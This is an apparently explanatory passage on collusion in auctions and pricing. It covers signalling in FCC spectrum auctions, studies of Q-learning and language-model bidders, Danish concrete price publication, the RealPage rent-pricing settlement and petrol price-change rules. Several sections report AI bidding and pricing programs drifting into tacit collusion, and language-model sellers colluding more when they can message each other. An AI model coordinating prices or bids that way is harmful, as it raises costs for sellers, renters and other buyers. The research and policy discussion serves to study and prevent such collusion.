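The direct effect on prices looks small. Cramton and Schwartz predicted each licence's price from features such as the market's population growth, earlier licence prices and the number of early bidders. The licences that companies won after a successful signal sold for $12 million to $18 million less in total than predicted, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. More than half of the shortfall came from one licence in Seattle. Retaliation raised the prices of the targeted licences by about $5.5 million in total.

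This estimate leaves out licences that rivals didn't contest because a threat alone deterred them, so Cramton and Schwartz also compared the prices bidders paid. After adjusting for differences between markets, the six bidders paid about $3.06 per resident for D and E licences, while other bidders paid $4.41. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the six paid $1.23 and the others $1.47. If signalling caused even part of this gap, it cost far more than the direct estimate suggests.

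But the six may have paid less for other reasons. AT&T was one of them and won more licences than anyone else. In a 2006 submission to the FCC, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that when AT&T was bidding on one of two equivalent blocks, rivals tended to choose the other, even when it cost up to 50% more. The rivals may have feared retaliation, or they may just have wanted to avoid bidding against a richer company. In the second case, AT&T would have had the advantage without sending any signals.

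### A menu of bids

The FCC moved to fine one company, Mercury, $650,000. Mercury called its trailing digits "nothing more than gamesmanship", according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. In November 1998 the Justice Department sued Mercury, Omnipoint and a third bidder, and settled with all three the same day. The companies promised not to put licence numbers in their bids for ten years. Like the bans on the airlines, these decrees bound only the defendants. They also added little, because the FCC had already changed its software so that nobody could choose the digits, as RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings* noted.

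Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, report that the FCC stopped letting bidders type in any amount. Bidders instead had to click on one of typically nine amounts, starting at the minimum acceptable bid and rising in steps of about 10%. The FCC also limited how often a company could withdraw a bid.

Honest bidders lost very little. They could no longer beat a rival in the same round by a single dollar, as the 1,551 bids ending in 1 in the earlier auction were probably meant to do. The change also kept them from adding a zero by mistake, as several had done.

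Bidders can in principle still send a code through their choices from a menu. Three bids with nine options each allow 729 combinations, enough to identify one of 493 markets. But choosing a higher option adds roughly $100,000 to a bid on a million-dollar licence, whereas a code in the bid's last digits added at most $999.

The menu's effect on bidding is hard to judge. In a 1995–96 auction with typed bids, 51% of bids were exactly the minimum, compared with about 99% in the two auctions with nine options that Bajari and Yeo studied. But only 4% of the earlier bids had exceeded the minimum by more than 5%, so most of the change was the disappearance of small, odd amounts above the minimum, which the menu no longer offered.

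The menu also did not prevent the more basic method of retaliating without a code. Cramton and Schwartz counted a bout as successful if the company won the licence it wanted within five rounds. By that standard, 12 of 23 bouts with codes succeeded, as did 7 of 14 without them. The numbers are small and depend on judgement, but there is no sign that the codes made retaliation work better.

Bajari and Yeo found a clear case in a 2006 auction, long after the digits had gone. T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii since round 55 when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. That was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again.

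### Hiding the names

T-Mobile could respond like this because the FCC's results showed who had outbid it and what else that company wanted. Before the 2006 auction, the FCC had proposed to publish only the leading bids, without the bidders' names. The Justice Department supported the idea because a company that doesn't know who outbid it cannot easily punish that bidder or keep to an agreement with it.

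Its best example came from Roanoke, Virginia, where an earlier auction had offered three nearly identical licences. Affiliates of three large carriers were the only bidders left, one on each licence, when a smaller company joined the bidding. One affiliate kept bidding against the newcomer instead of switching to either of the other two licences, and paid nearly 25% more than the other affiliates. If that affiliate had not known who held those licences, it would have had little reason to avoid them.

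Several companies objected, some because they wanted to know which technology their neighbours would use, since this affects interference and roaming. MetroPCS later argued that small firms rely on the names of other bidders to reassure their lenders. Cramton, in a declaration for T-Mobile, also wanted the names to stay public, because few bidders had retaliated in the past and those who did had only sometimes succeeded. The Justice Department responded by citing the discounts in Cramton's earlier work with Schwartz.

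In reply to the technical objection, the department said that the leading bidder partway through an auction may not win, and that many companies would choose their equipment only after the auction. According to RCR Wireless, the FCC added that bidders would still see the number of bids and the winning amounts, and could draw on years of past licence sales. These replies answer the technical objection better than the one about lenders, who may care who else is bidding as well as how much.

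The FCC compromised by agreeing to hide the names only if competition looked weak, meaning that the bidders' combined eligibility was less than three times the licences on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public, and T-Mobile could see whom to punish. For its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz, the FCC hid the names regardless of how much competition it expected, and it has done so in later auctions too. The *Summary of Competitive Bidding Procedures for Auctions 101* shows that it also withheld the licences each company had applied for and the size of its deposit, which rivals might have used to guess who was bidding.

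Under their strictest definition of retaliation, Bajari and Yeo found 38 bouts in the 2006 auction and 17 in the 2008 auction, which had more than twice as many bids. The rate fell from about 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per thousand bids.

Bidders in 2008 could not see who had outbid them, so most of that year's 17 bouts were probably coincidences or lucky guesses. If coincidences were equally common per bid in 2006, they would explain about 8 of that year's 38 bouts, leaving around 30 that look deliberate. Hiding the names seems to have removed most of the targeted retaliation. It is much less clear whether this raised prices, because the two auctions sold different kinds of spectrum to different companies.

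### Sealed bids

Bidders in an open auction can react to each other's bids before anything is sold, even when their names are hidden. Economists therefore usually advise a seller who fears collusion to take sealed bids and open them all at once.

In an open ascending auction, rivals can respond before the sale, so a company that breaks an agreement to leave Rochester alone provokes a higher bid and gains nothing in the meantime. The delay k is therefore zero and δ^k equals 1, so the condition for lasting collusion holds however impatient the bidders are. If the bids are sealed and the winner pays its own bid, a company that cheats can win at least one licence before anyone reacts.

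Open bidding can also weaken competition without any signals. Cramton and Schwartz give an example with two identical licences and two bidders, each of whom values a second licence as much as the first. Each bidder's value for a licence is between 0 and 100, and only that bidder knows it. The price rises until the bidders together want no more than two licences, and both pay that price.

Suppose one bidder values each licence at 80, the price is still zero, and the rival has just cut its demand to one licence. Settling for one licence now earns 80, while holding out for both until the rival gives up earns only 64 on average. Each bidder can work this out about the other, so both ask for one licence at the start and the seller receives nothing. Under the example's assumptions, this is the only outcome the open auction allows, whereas sealed bids also allow one in which both companies bid their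 full value for both licences.

A drawback of sealed bidding is that companies can't learn from each other's bids, and those that need several licences together have to guess which ones they will get. It also offers less protection against coordination when the same companies meet in one auction after another, because they can retaliate in the next one.

### Programs that bid low without punishing anyone

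This repetition is extreme in online advertising, where an auction for one slot lasts a fraction of a second and an advertiser may enter thousands a day, usually through software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested what happens when Q-learning programs bid in such auctions.

Two programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's. If each program maximized only its payoff from the current auction, both would bid 0.95 in either format. The programs kept one running estimate for each bid and had no other memory of past auctions. In the basic version, the auctioneer did not reveal the rival's bid. Each of the 1,000 runs per format lasted a million auctions.

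The programs ended up bidding 0.95 in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions the seller received only 0.24 on average. A reward-punishment scheme can't explain the low first-price revenue, because the programs didn't remember each other's past actions.

Suppose both bidders bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it keeps bidding 0.35. The other now keeps losing and experiments until it too bids 0.35. Each again wins half the time, but now earns only 0.325 on average. Both still have a higher recorded estimate of earnings for 0.30, so they tend to return to it, and if they try it at about the same time, they find that they do earn more.

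In a second-price auction, a program that outbids its rival pays the same price whether it wins by a little or a lot. It gains nothing by lowering its bid to just above the rival's, so there is no downward pressure on bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. The results barely changed when the programs could experiment only with neighbouring bids, so trouble finding profitable bids in first-price auctions, where bidding far too high wastes money, doesn't seem to explain them. Nor does it seem that second-price bidders bid high because they never came across low bids. When both programs started at 0.40, the second-price pair still climbed to 0.95, given enough experimentation, while the first-price pair stayed low. An artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in second-price auctions too, which is good evidence that the downward pull explains the low bids.

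### Telling bidders what would have won

The auctioneer can remove this pull by telling each bidder, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then work out what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned and update its estimates for all of them, instead of only for the bid it made.

When the two programs have just moved up to 0.35, each learns from the new information that 0.30 would have lost, so its high old estimate for 0.30 drops sharply. Each also learns that 0.40 would have won outright and earned 0.60 instead of 0.325. The programs keep raising their bids until they reach 0.90, where sharing the wins and outbidding the rival both earn 0.05. In 500 runs with this feedback, they competed almost perfectly. Google started giving buyers the same figure in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Google's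 decision fits the theory, but Banchio and Skrzypacz did not measure its effect on Google's revenue.

Disclosure helped here but did harm in the spectrum auctions because the bidders learned different things. From the FCC's results, a company could learn which rival had bid against it and where it could hurt that rival. The lowest winning bid shows a bidder what it could have earned by bidding differently. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) recommends that regulators make roughly this distinction, between information that programs need to optimise properly and information that predictably helps them coordinate.

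With only two bidders, telling a bidder the lowest bid that would have won also reveals its rival's bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that owners could switch to programs that remember recent bids, which might use this figure to enforce a collusive arrangement. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues used the previous period's prices in much the same way. An auctioneer controls what bidders are told but not how their software uses it. The feedback is probably safest in large anonymous auctions, where it reveals little about any one rival.

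Other rules helped less. With a reserve price of 0.20, below which the seller would not sell, programs in first-price auctions bid somewhat higher but still coordinated. Adding a third program made low bids harder to sustain, unless the programs put more weight on the future.

Later experiments also make the choice of format look less decisive. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids in first-price auctions depended on the programs' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set high to encourage experimentation. Bids were significantly higher when a Q-learning program faced a different kind of learner. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the format made almost no difference to revenue on average when bidders used Q-learning. Second-price auctions raised more money with another family of learning programs,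 and first-price auctions raised more with programs that spread a fixed budget over time. A seller who doesn't know what software the bidders use therefore can't rely on either format to raise more money.

### Lowest bid wins

Governments often buy roads and buildings through sealed auctions in which the lowest bid wins. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) simulates these auctions with learning programs that were not designed to cooperate. Each program chose between a fair price and one 30% higher. The higher price was profitable only if every program chose it, because otherwise the contract went to those that bid the fair price. The experiments used two or five bidders, of equal or unequal strength, and ran for 100 auctions.

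With two equal bidders, both programs chose the high price between 3% and 16% of the time by the end under four of the five learning methods reported. Even 16% is little evidence of coordination, because two programs that each independently chose the high price 40% of the time would both choose it in 16% of auctions. The other outcomes also match independent choice at that rate. With five bidders, all five bid high at most 2% of the time under these four methods.

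The exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), a method that always picks the action with the highest plausible payoff. Two equal UCB programs both bid high 58% of the time and chose different prices only 2% of the time. This is probably because UCB hardly uses chance, so identical programs with identical experiences make identical choices. They rarely undercut each other, so they learn only that bidding high together earns more than bidding low together. With five bidders of unequal strength, whose experiences differ, unanimous high bids fell to 8%. If this explanation is right, a market full of copies of one bidding agent is riskier than the average result suggests.

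The low figures for the other methods are only mildly reassuring. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs had up to a million auctions to drift towards low bids, and 100 auctions may be too few for a similar drift to appear.

There is less evidence on language-model bidders. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that auction formats rank in the same order with language models as with people, so experience with human bidders is a reasonable first guide to choosing a format. That finding doesn't show whether language-model bidders would collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both buyers and sellers were language-model agents, sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Bidders who can bid any number can also send messages through their bids, and a language model that has the list of markets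 could probably recognise 378 as Rochester without any practice.

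## Concrete and rents: what sellers may learn about one another

In a large auction, a bidder can learn from the lowest winning bid how it could have done better, without identifying any rival. Denmark's competition authority gave concrete producers far more information in 1994, when it began publishing the prices that individual producers had actually charged. It hoped that builders would use the figures to find cheaper concrete. Within a year the price had risen by 15% to 20%, and Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) argue in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that publication caused the increase.

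### Secret discounts on concrete

Ready-mixed concrete stays usable for about two hours in a lorry, so a plant rarely delivers further than twenty miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but usually fewer than five could serve a given building site. Two firms, 4K and the larger Unicon, owned plants across the country. Unicon belonged to the only Danish cement producer.

Producers' public list prices rarely changed, and in each region the two big firms' list prices were almost identical. Producers competed through confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31% of the list price. The authority, the Competition Council, thought this secrecy protected producers, since a builder couldn't easily tell whether another plant would charge less. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoices for two common grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each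 plant's list price, the average price its customers had paid and the average of its five lowest prices. The figures were usually about three months old.

The Council released the January 1994 figures on 8 April and the April figures on 5 July. By October the average price of the two grades had risen 19%, while consumer prices had risen 1.9%.

Albaek and colleagues looked most closely at four plants that together had nearly the whole local market around Aarhus, the country's second-largest city. The plants' lowest prices hardly moved between January and April, and their average prices rose a little. Prices then rose by 20% to 25% between April and July and stayed roughly level afterward. The plants' prices had differed from their common average by up to 30% early on, but by the end the largest discounts had gone and the differences were 2% to 4%.

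A secret discount is an ideal way to undercut a rival, because the rival can't respond to a discount it doesn't know about. Publication cut the delay before a response to a few months. If a plant started discounting in January, the discount appeared in the April release. If it started in February and kept going, the discount appeared in July. A delay of a few months is very long for pricing software, but it is far shorter than the five years or more that undercutting at the coffee stands had to go unanswered to be profitable.

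The producers could hardly have set this up themselves. Their trade association told the researchers that members did not report sales prices to it. Albaek and colleagues point out that a member who gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, and that the Council would probably have objected to members reporting prices to the association. The Council took its figures from invoices, so every producer could trust them.

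Publication may also have discouraged discounts by showing customers what others paid. A builder who reads that somebody else paid 35% below list will ask for the same, so a plant that gives one customer a large discount risks having to give it to many. That risk would remove the largest discounts even if no producer reacted to its rivals. The Danish figures can't separate this effect from coordination, but under either explanation publication raised the price.

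### What else could have raised the price

Rising demand is the obvious alternative explanation, because Danish construction was recovering from a deep recession in 1994. Concrete production rose by almost 20% that year but was still below its 1991 level. Plants also had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, they ran at about 41% of capacity and the lorries at 62%, even though the country produced over 50% more concrete than in 1994. Firms short of lorries in one town could have brought them in from another.

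Costs don't explain the increase either. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and the price of cement, the main raw material, fell. The average value of all Danish concrete, including grades whose prices the Council did not publish, also rose much less than the prices of the two published grades.

The regional pattern is more persuasive. Prices jumped in Aarhus, which had close competitors and nearly complete figures. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled plants were so far apart that they hardly competed. This pattern would be expected if the figures helped rivals watch each other. The national increase of 19% also mostly reflects Aarhus, whose six sampled plants made up about 70% of the index.

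The study has no prices from before January 1994, which is a serious gap. The Council had some but refused to release them. If producers around Aarhus had been fighting a price war that happened to end that spring, the figures would look much the same. The study also has no comparable prices from regions where prices weren't published, and no data on individual firms' costs. But the timing fits publication well, and the study cites two others that similarly found that American rail freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose their contract terms.

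The Council came to a similar view of its policy. It had noticed that actual prices were moving closer to list prices, as it had wanted, but only because actual prices had risen. It stopped publishing actual prices in December 1996. Governments that publish petrol prices for drivers run a similar risk.

### A shared pool of rents

American landlords also give discounts that their competitors can't easily see. If a landlord advertises an apartment at $1,800 a month and gives a new tenant one month free, the effective rent over a year is $1,650 a month. A competitor who checks the website sees only the advertised rent, but RealPage, a Texas company that sells pricing software to landlords, collected the effective rents.

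The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the government's allegations and the settlement. RealPage had, by its own estimate, at least 80% of the market for such software. Landlords used its two main pricing products for about 3 million apartments. RealPage drew on data from over 16 million, because it also sold landlords programs for collecting rent and managing leases. Every night it received the terms of signed leases and renewals, including discounts. It also knew how many people had visited or applied, and which apartments would soon be empty.

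In the government's account, the software turned this pool into a daily recommendation roughly as follows:

1. It picked out a building's peers, meaning nearby buildings with similar apartments and similar effective rents.
2. It calculated the lowest and highest market rents from the peers' signed leases. It would not recommend a rent below the lowest, but it could recommend one above the highest.
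3. It forecast how many apartments the landlord would let. If lettings were off target, it recommended a change. If they were on target but the peers' rents had risen, it recommended an increase anyway, to keep the building's place in the range.
4. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, using data from other buildings as well, and chose the size of the change.
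5. It set a price for each apartment and length of lease. It charged more for leases that would end when many others did, so that the landlord would not have to fill a lot of apartments at once.

The last step could use competitors' expected vacancies, so their data could influence a landlord's rents even if the landlord rejected every recommendation.

The airlines had never signed anything, so the government had to infer an agreement from their filings, but landlords had signed licences with RealPage. The Department of Justice argued that these licences amounted to two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share confidential data with competitors and another to use the software in a way that aligned their rents. It quoted a RealPage vice-president as saying that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

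In Aarhus, each producer set its own price after reading about the others. RealPage, by contrast, received all the figures and advised the competitors. A landlord didn't need to study a rival's discounts or decide how to respond, because the software did both. But a landlord who ignored the advice could still undercut the rest, so the government also objected to RealPage's pressure on landlords to follow it. The company urged them to switch on automatic acceptance, made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, and assigned advisers to keep property managers following its recommendations.

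### What the settlement allows

RealPage and the federal government filed their proposed settlement, a consent decree, on 24 November 2025. It treats recommending rents for a particular building and training the software's underlying models as separate activities. In training, RealPage uses past data to estimate how renters behave in general.

The decree sets these limits on data:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use the landlord's own records and public information, but not other landlords' confidential data. There are two narrow exceptions. A building with less than two years of records may borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area if its owner has no comparable one, and RealPage may still make some use of market surveys it gathered before 30 September 2024.
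- In training, other landlords' data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
- RealPage may use other landlords' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew at a given rent.
- Its three existing models may take account of location, but no more precisely than by state. Any other model trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
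- RealPage may not show a landlord other landlords' confidential data in its pricing software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", apart from the old surveys.

The state limit in the decree applies to training, although Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, described it as a limit on how finely RealPage may report rents to subscribers. RealPage can't get around the ban on disclosure by giving landlords a statewide average.

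A second group of terms concerns the pressure to accept recommendations:

- RealPage may offer automatic acceptance only if each landlord sets its own limits, including the largest increase or decrease.
- If the software caps how far a recommendation may move in a day, the cap must be the same in both directions, and the landlord chooses it.
- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the bottom of the market range as they rise above the top.
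- When a building reaches its target occupancy, the software may raise its recommended rent only on the basis of that building's own information.
- RealPage may not obstruct or discourage landlords who want to reject a recommendation. It may not reward them for accepting one, or reward its own staff for persuading them.

These terms remove a bias towards higher rents, but a landlord can still choose wide limits and let the software set every price. The limits on data therefore matter more, because automatically accepting a recommendation does much less harm if it no longer depends on competitors' confidential leases.

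A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement, Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no penalty to the federal government and, according to WSOC-TV, did not have to admit wrongdoing. The decree lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years and may inspect the software's code. The monitor's reports go to the government, which generally may not publish them, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the restrictions work.

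RealPage has presented the outcome as a victory, and one of its lawyers told The Real Deal (2025) that the decree would "bless" the legality of its products. But a group of states has told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers, and a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

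The decree binds RealPage rather than everyone who prices apartments, so it is not quite an environment rule. In practice it comes close, because so many landlords used RealPage. Separate settlements cover some of the landlords, whatever software they choose. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments, agreed to stop using any pricing product that relies on confidential data and to stop giving such data to other landlords. A rival software company outside these settlements is bound only by the general law.

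### How much the software raised rents

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They worked out which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched this to rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They then estimated how renters choose between buildings, and tested whether the data fitted better with each company maximising its own profit or with companies that used the same software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit maximisation fitted better, and it implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment.

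In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate, about $70 a month for apartments priced by algorithm. On a rent of $1,500, the two estimates amount to roughly 2% and 5%, both far below the increase in Danish concrete prices. Part of the reason may be that the four plants around Aarhus had nearly the whole market, whereas North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

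RealPage denies that it raised rents, and told The Real Deal that its data had historically pushed them lower. Calder-Wang and Kim's own results offer some support for this. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in good times but also cut them more in bad times, as one would expect from a program that responds faster to demand. The larger cuts also fit poorly with the government's description of software that resisted every decrease.

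The $25 estimate is also indirect, because nobody observed what the same landlords would have charged without shared data. It depends on assumptions about renters' choices and landlords' costs, and the gap between $25 and $70 shows how much such estimates can differ. Still, faster pricing alone would not explain why the rents were fitted better by assuming that landlords maximized their joint profit than by assuming that each maximized its own. Some coordination therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

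### Whether old or averaged data is safe

Lawyers have often treated data as safe to share once it is old enough or combines enough firms. From 1996, American guidelines for health care protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. Businesses in other industries came to rely on the same test. The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023.

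The Danish figures would have come close to meeting the age test, since they were about three months old and came from a public authority. They would have failed the test of aggregation, because the Council published each plant separately. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who receives the data | Age | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, 1994–96 | Builders and producers | About three months | Each plant |
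| RealPage before the decree | The software; landlords also see market ranges | As recent as the previous day | Each lease |
| RealPage now, recommending a rent | The software | No age limit | The landlord's own records and public information, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage now, training its models | The software | At least 12 months, from ended leases | Location no finer than the state |

Limiting the age of data prevents some uses of it but not others. The Department of Justice based its limit on how long a rent stays in force. Most leases run for 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so a lease that has ended is a poor guide to what a competitor's tenants pay today. To cover the exceptions, the department treats any lease data at least 16 months old as if the lease had ended. The limit makes sense if the danger is that software will copy current rents.

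By that standard the Danish figures were already out of date. The Council published January's concrete prices long after the sales, but producers could still see who had sold cheaply. Old data is nearly as useful as new data for punishing a competitor. If RealPage published each landlord's rents by name, even the decree's 12 months would be far too short to prevent punishment.

The decree also stops landlords from seeing the old data, so it does not rely on age in this way. It therefore does not establish that 12-month-old data is safe in general. Holt, Phibbs and colleagues, lawyers who analysed the settlement, likewise expect the department to judge age by the market and how the data is used, rather than by a single number.

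Averaging deals with punishment more directly, if the average covers enough sellers. With only two coffee stands, each owner can work out the other's price from the average. If the published average is €2.90 and one owner charged €3, the other charged €2.80. With ten stands of equal size, one stand's cut from €3 to €2.80 lowers the average by only two cents. The other owners may suspect that somebody has cut, but they can't tell who, and they may not be able to tell a small cut from ordinary variation. Around Aarhus the four plants had only three owners, so a local average would have given little protection.

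Geographic limits have the same weakness when the area is small. The department accepted statewide data in training because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in its complaint. But the decree also counts the District of Columbia as a state, and the District is only part of the Washington metropolitan area. A limit based on a minimum number of competing owners would handle such cases better.

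Where the averaging happens also matters. Before the decree, RealPage's software showed landlords a range of market rents but calculated its recommendations from individual leases. A rule that restricted only what people can see on a screen would not have changed how the software used those leases. For AI agents, the rule has to cover the data the program receives.

Even a program with no confidential data can make competitors' rents more alike if they all use it. To limit this, the decree bars RealPage from using the same invented demand curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. RealPage sometimes uses such curves, built without any real leases, when a building has too little history. But it may still offer all its customers the same trained models. Those models can contain patterns that remain useful for more than a year, such as how large an increase tenants will usually accept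 before they move. A landlord could use that knowledge to charge more without coordinating with anyone.

### State laws

The federal decree leaves states free to impose stricter rules, and some already have. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends prices. It applies to both public and confidential data, however old. It is fully an environment rule because it covers every landlord and every such product in the state's rental market.

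California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries but is narrower in the conduct it prohibits. Businesses may not use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or pressure another business to adopt the algorithm's price. A business that freely follows a recommendation, without an agreement to do so, may still be within the law.

Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, argues that regulators should focus less on whether algorithms have colluded in a human sense and more on what data they use and how designers build them. The two cases support this for confidential data. A regulator can check whether a program receives competitors' leases much more easily than it can prove what the program's owners intended.

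Restrictions on confidential data do not cover prices that anyone can look up. Under the decree, RealPage's software may still read competitors' advertised rents every day, and so may any program a landlord builds alone. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to punish price cuts using only the previous period's prices. The decree does remove unadvertised discounts from the software's daily recommendations, so a landlord can again quietly undercut competitors by offering a free month without feeding that discount into the competitors' recommendations.

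## Petrol stations: limits on when prices may change

Petrol stations display their prices on roadside signs, where both drivers and competitors can read them. Restricting what sellers learn about each other, as the RealPage decree does, would therefore achieve little here. Some governments have instead limited when stations may change their prices.

Petrol prices in many cities move in a pattern that economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Suppose two neighbouring stations both charge €1.90 a litre. One cuts its price to €1.89, the other cuts to €1.88, and they keep undercutting each other until they earn almost nothing. One then raises its price back to €1.90, and the other follows. The first to raise its price loses customers until the other follows, so each would rather wait. A rule on when prices may change can affect how long a cut goes unanswered and how much business a station loses by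 raising its price first.

| Rule | Increases | Cuts | How soon a rival can answer a cut | A station that raises its price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | After a day | Must keep that price for 24 hours |
| Austria, from 2011 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | At once | Can cut again at once |
| Germany, from April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | At once | Can cut again at once |

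### Thursdays in Perth

Under Western Australia's scheme, FuelWatch, stations tell the state government each afternoon what they will charge the next day. The government publishes the prices that same afternoon, so drivers can decide whether to fill up tonight or tomorrow. The prices take effect at six in the morning and hold for 24 hours. In software markets this is called synchronous updating, because all the sellers change their prices at the same moment.

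A one-day delay barely changes the condition for lasting collusion. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit one day away is worth about 0.9997 of the same profit today, and the coffee stands needed only 0.6 to keep colluding. But FuelWatch made it more expensive to lead an increase. Before, a company that raised its price could watch for a few hours and back down if nobody followed. Under FuelWatch, it had to keep the high price for a whole day while its rivals sold for less.

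*(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing* (Wang, 2009) compared price cycles in Perth, the state capital, before and after the law. The cycles continued, but the big companies' decisions about when to lead an increase began to look random. Game theory predicts this when each player would prefer somebody else to go first.

The companies later found a way around the problem. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied fifteen years of prices from every station in the city. Around 2010, BP began raising its prices every Thursday, and its rivals learned to raise theirs on the same day. Once they all expected a Thursday increase, no company had to raise its prices before the others. Between Thursdays, the companies settled on cutting prices by 2 cents a litre each day. The change took about three years, and margins rose.

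FuelWatch may have helped BP by giving the companies a shared schedule for changing prices and a complete daily record of each other's prices. A study of one city can't prove this, and other Australian cities had weekly price cycles without such a law. But FuelWatch didn't prevent the coordination, even though it held every price constant for a day.

Short evaluations can miss patterns that take a long time to appear. The Thursday pattern appeared only after FuelWatch had been running for almost a decade, or roughly 3,500 rounds of pricing. Software sellers that changed their prices once a minute would complete that many rounds in two and a half days.

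### Austria's noon rule

Austria has limited price increases since 2009, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026), and the rule allowing them only at noon dates from 2011. That rule was meant to stop stations from raising prices several times a day while leaving them free to compete by cutting prices.

Obradovits (2014), in *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation*, showed how a limit on price increases could backfire even if stations don't collude. In the model, two stations sell in two periods and may not charge more in the second than in the first. Because a station that starts low can't raise its price later, both charge more in the first period and less in the second than they would without the rule. Their total expected profit doesn't change, but some drivers now wait for the lower price, and the inconvenience to them is a loss that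 benefits nobody.

The evidence on Austria is mixed, and economists summarise it differently. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, reports that Dewenter and co-authors found lower fuel prices in Austria and weaker effects in Western Australia. Siemroth also reports that Becker and co-authors found that prices fell substantially in the short run compared with a synthetic Austria, a weighted mix of other countries that represents Austria without the rule. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, cite the same study by Becker as part of the evidence that the rule had no clear effect on average prices.

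Both summaries would be fair if prices fell at first and the effect then wore off. Similarly, a 2025 study by Bernhardt and co-authors, which Siemroth also cites, found that greater market transparency may have partly offset the initial fall over time. Austria's experience therefore gave German politicians some reason to hope for lower prices, but little reason to expect them to last.

### German stations before the rule

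Since 2013, German stations have had to report their prices almost immediately to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, which passes them on to price-comparison apps. The system is meant to keep pricing transparent and make illegal price fixing easier to detect, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste).

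Publishing prices can lower them by helping drivers find cheap stations, or raise them by helping stations watch each other. In Germany, Montag and Winter estimated that the reporting system reduced retail margins by about 13%, while Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth found that prices rose. The case for publishing prices is stronger for petrol than it was for Danish concrete, because rival stations could already see each other's signs and drivers probably learned more than competitors did.

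Jung and colleagues note that Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations. This rewards low prices with free advertising and makes high prices a little harder for rivals to follow. Germany copied Austria's noon rule in 2026 but kept publishing every price.

Pricing software spread among German stations from about 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly, such as by changing prices more often or responding to rivals faster. A station might buy software because its local market is changing, which could itself affect margins, so they predicted each station's adoption from adoption across the rest of its brand.

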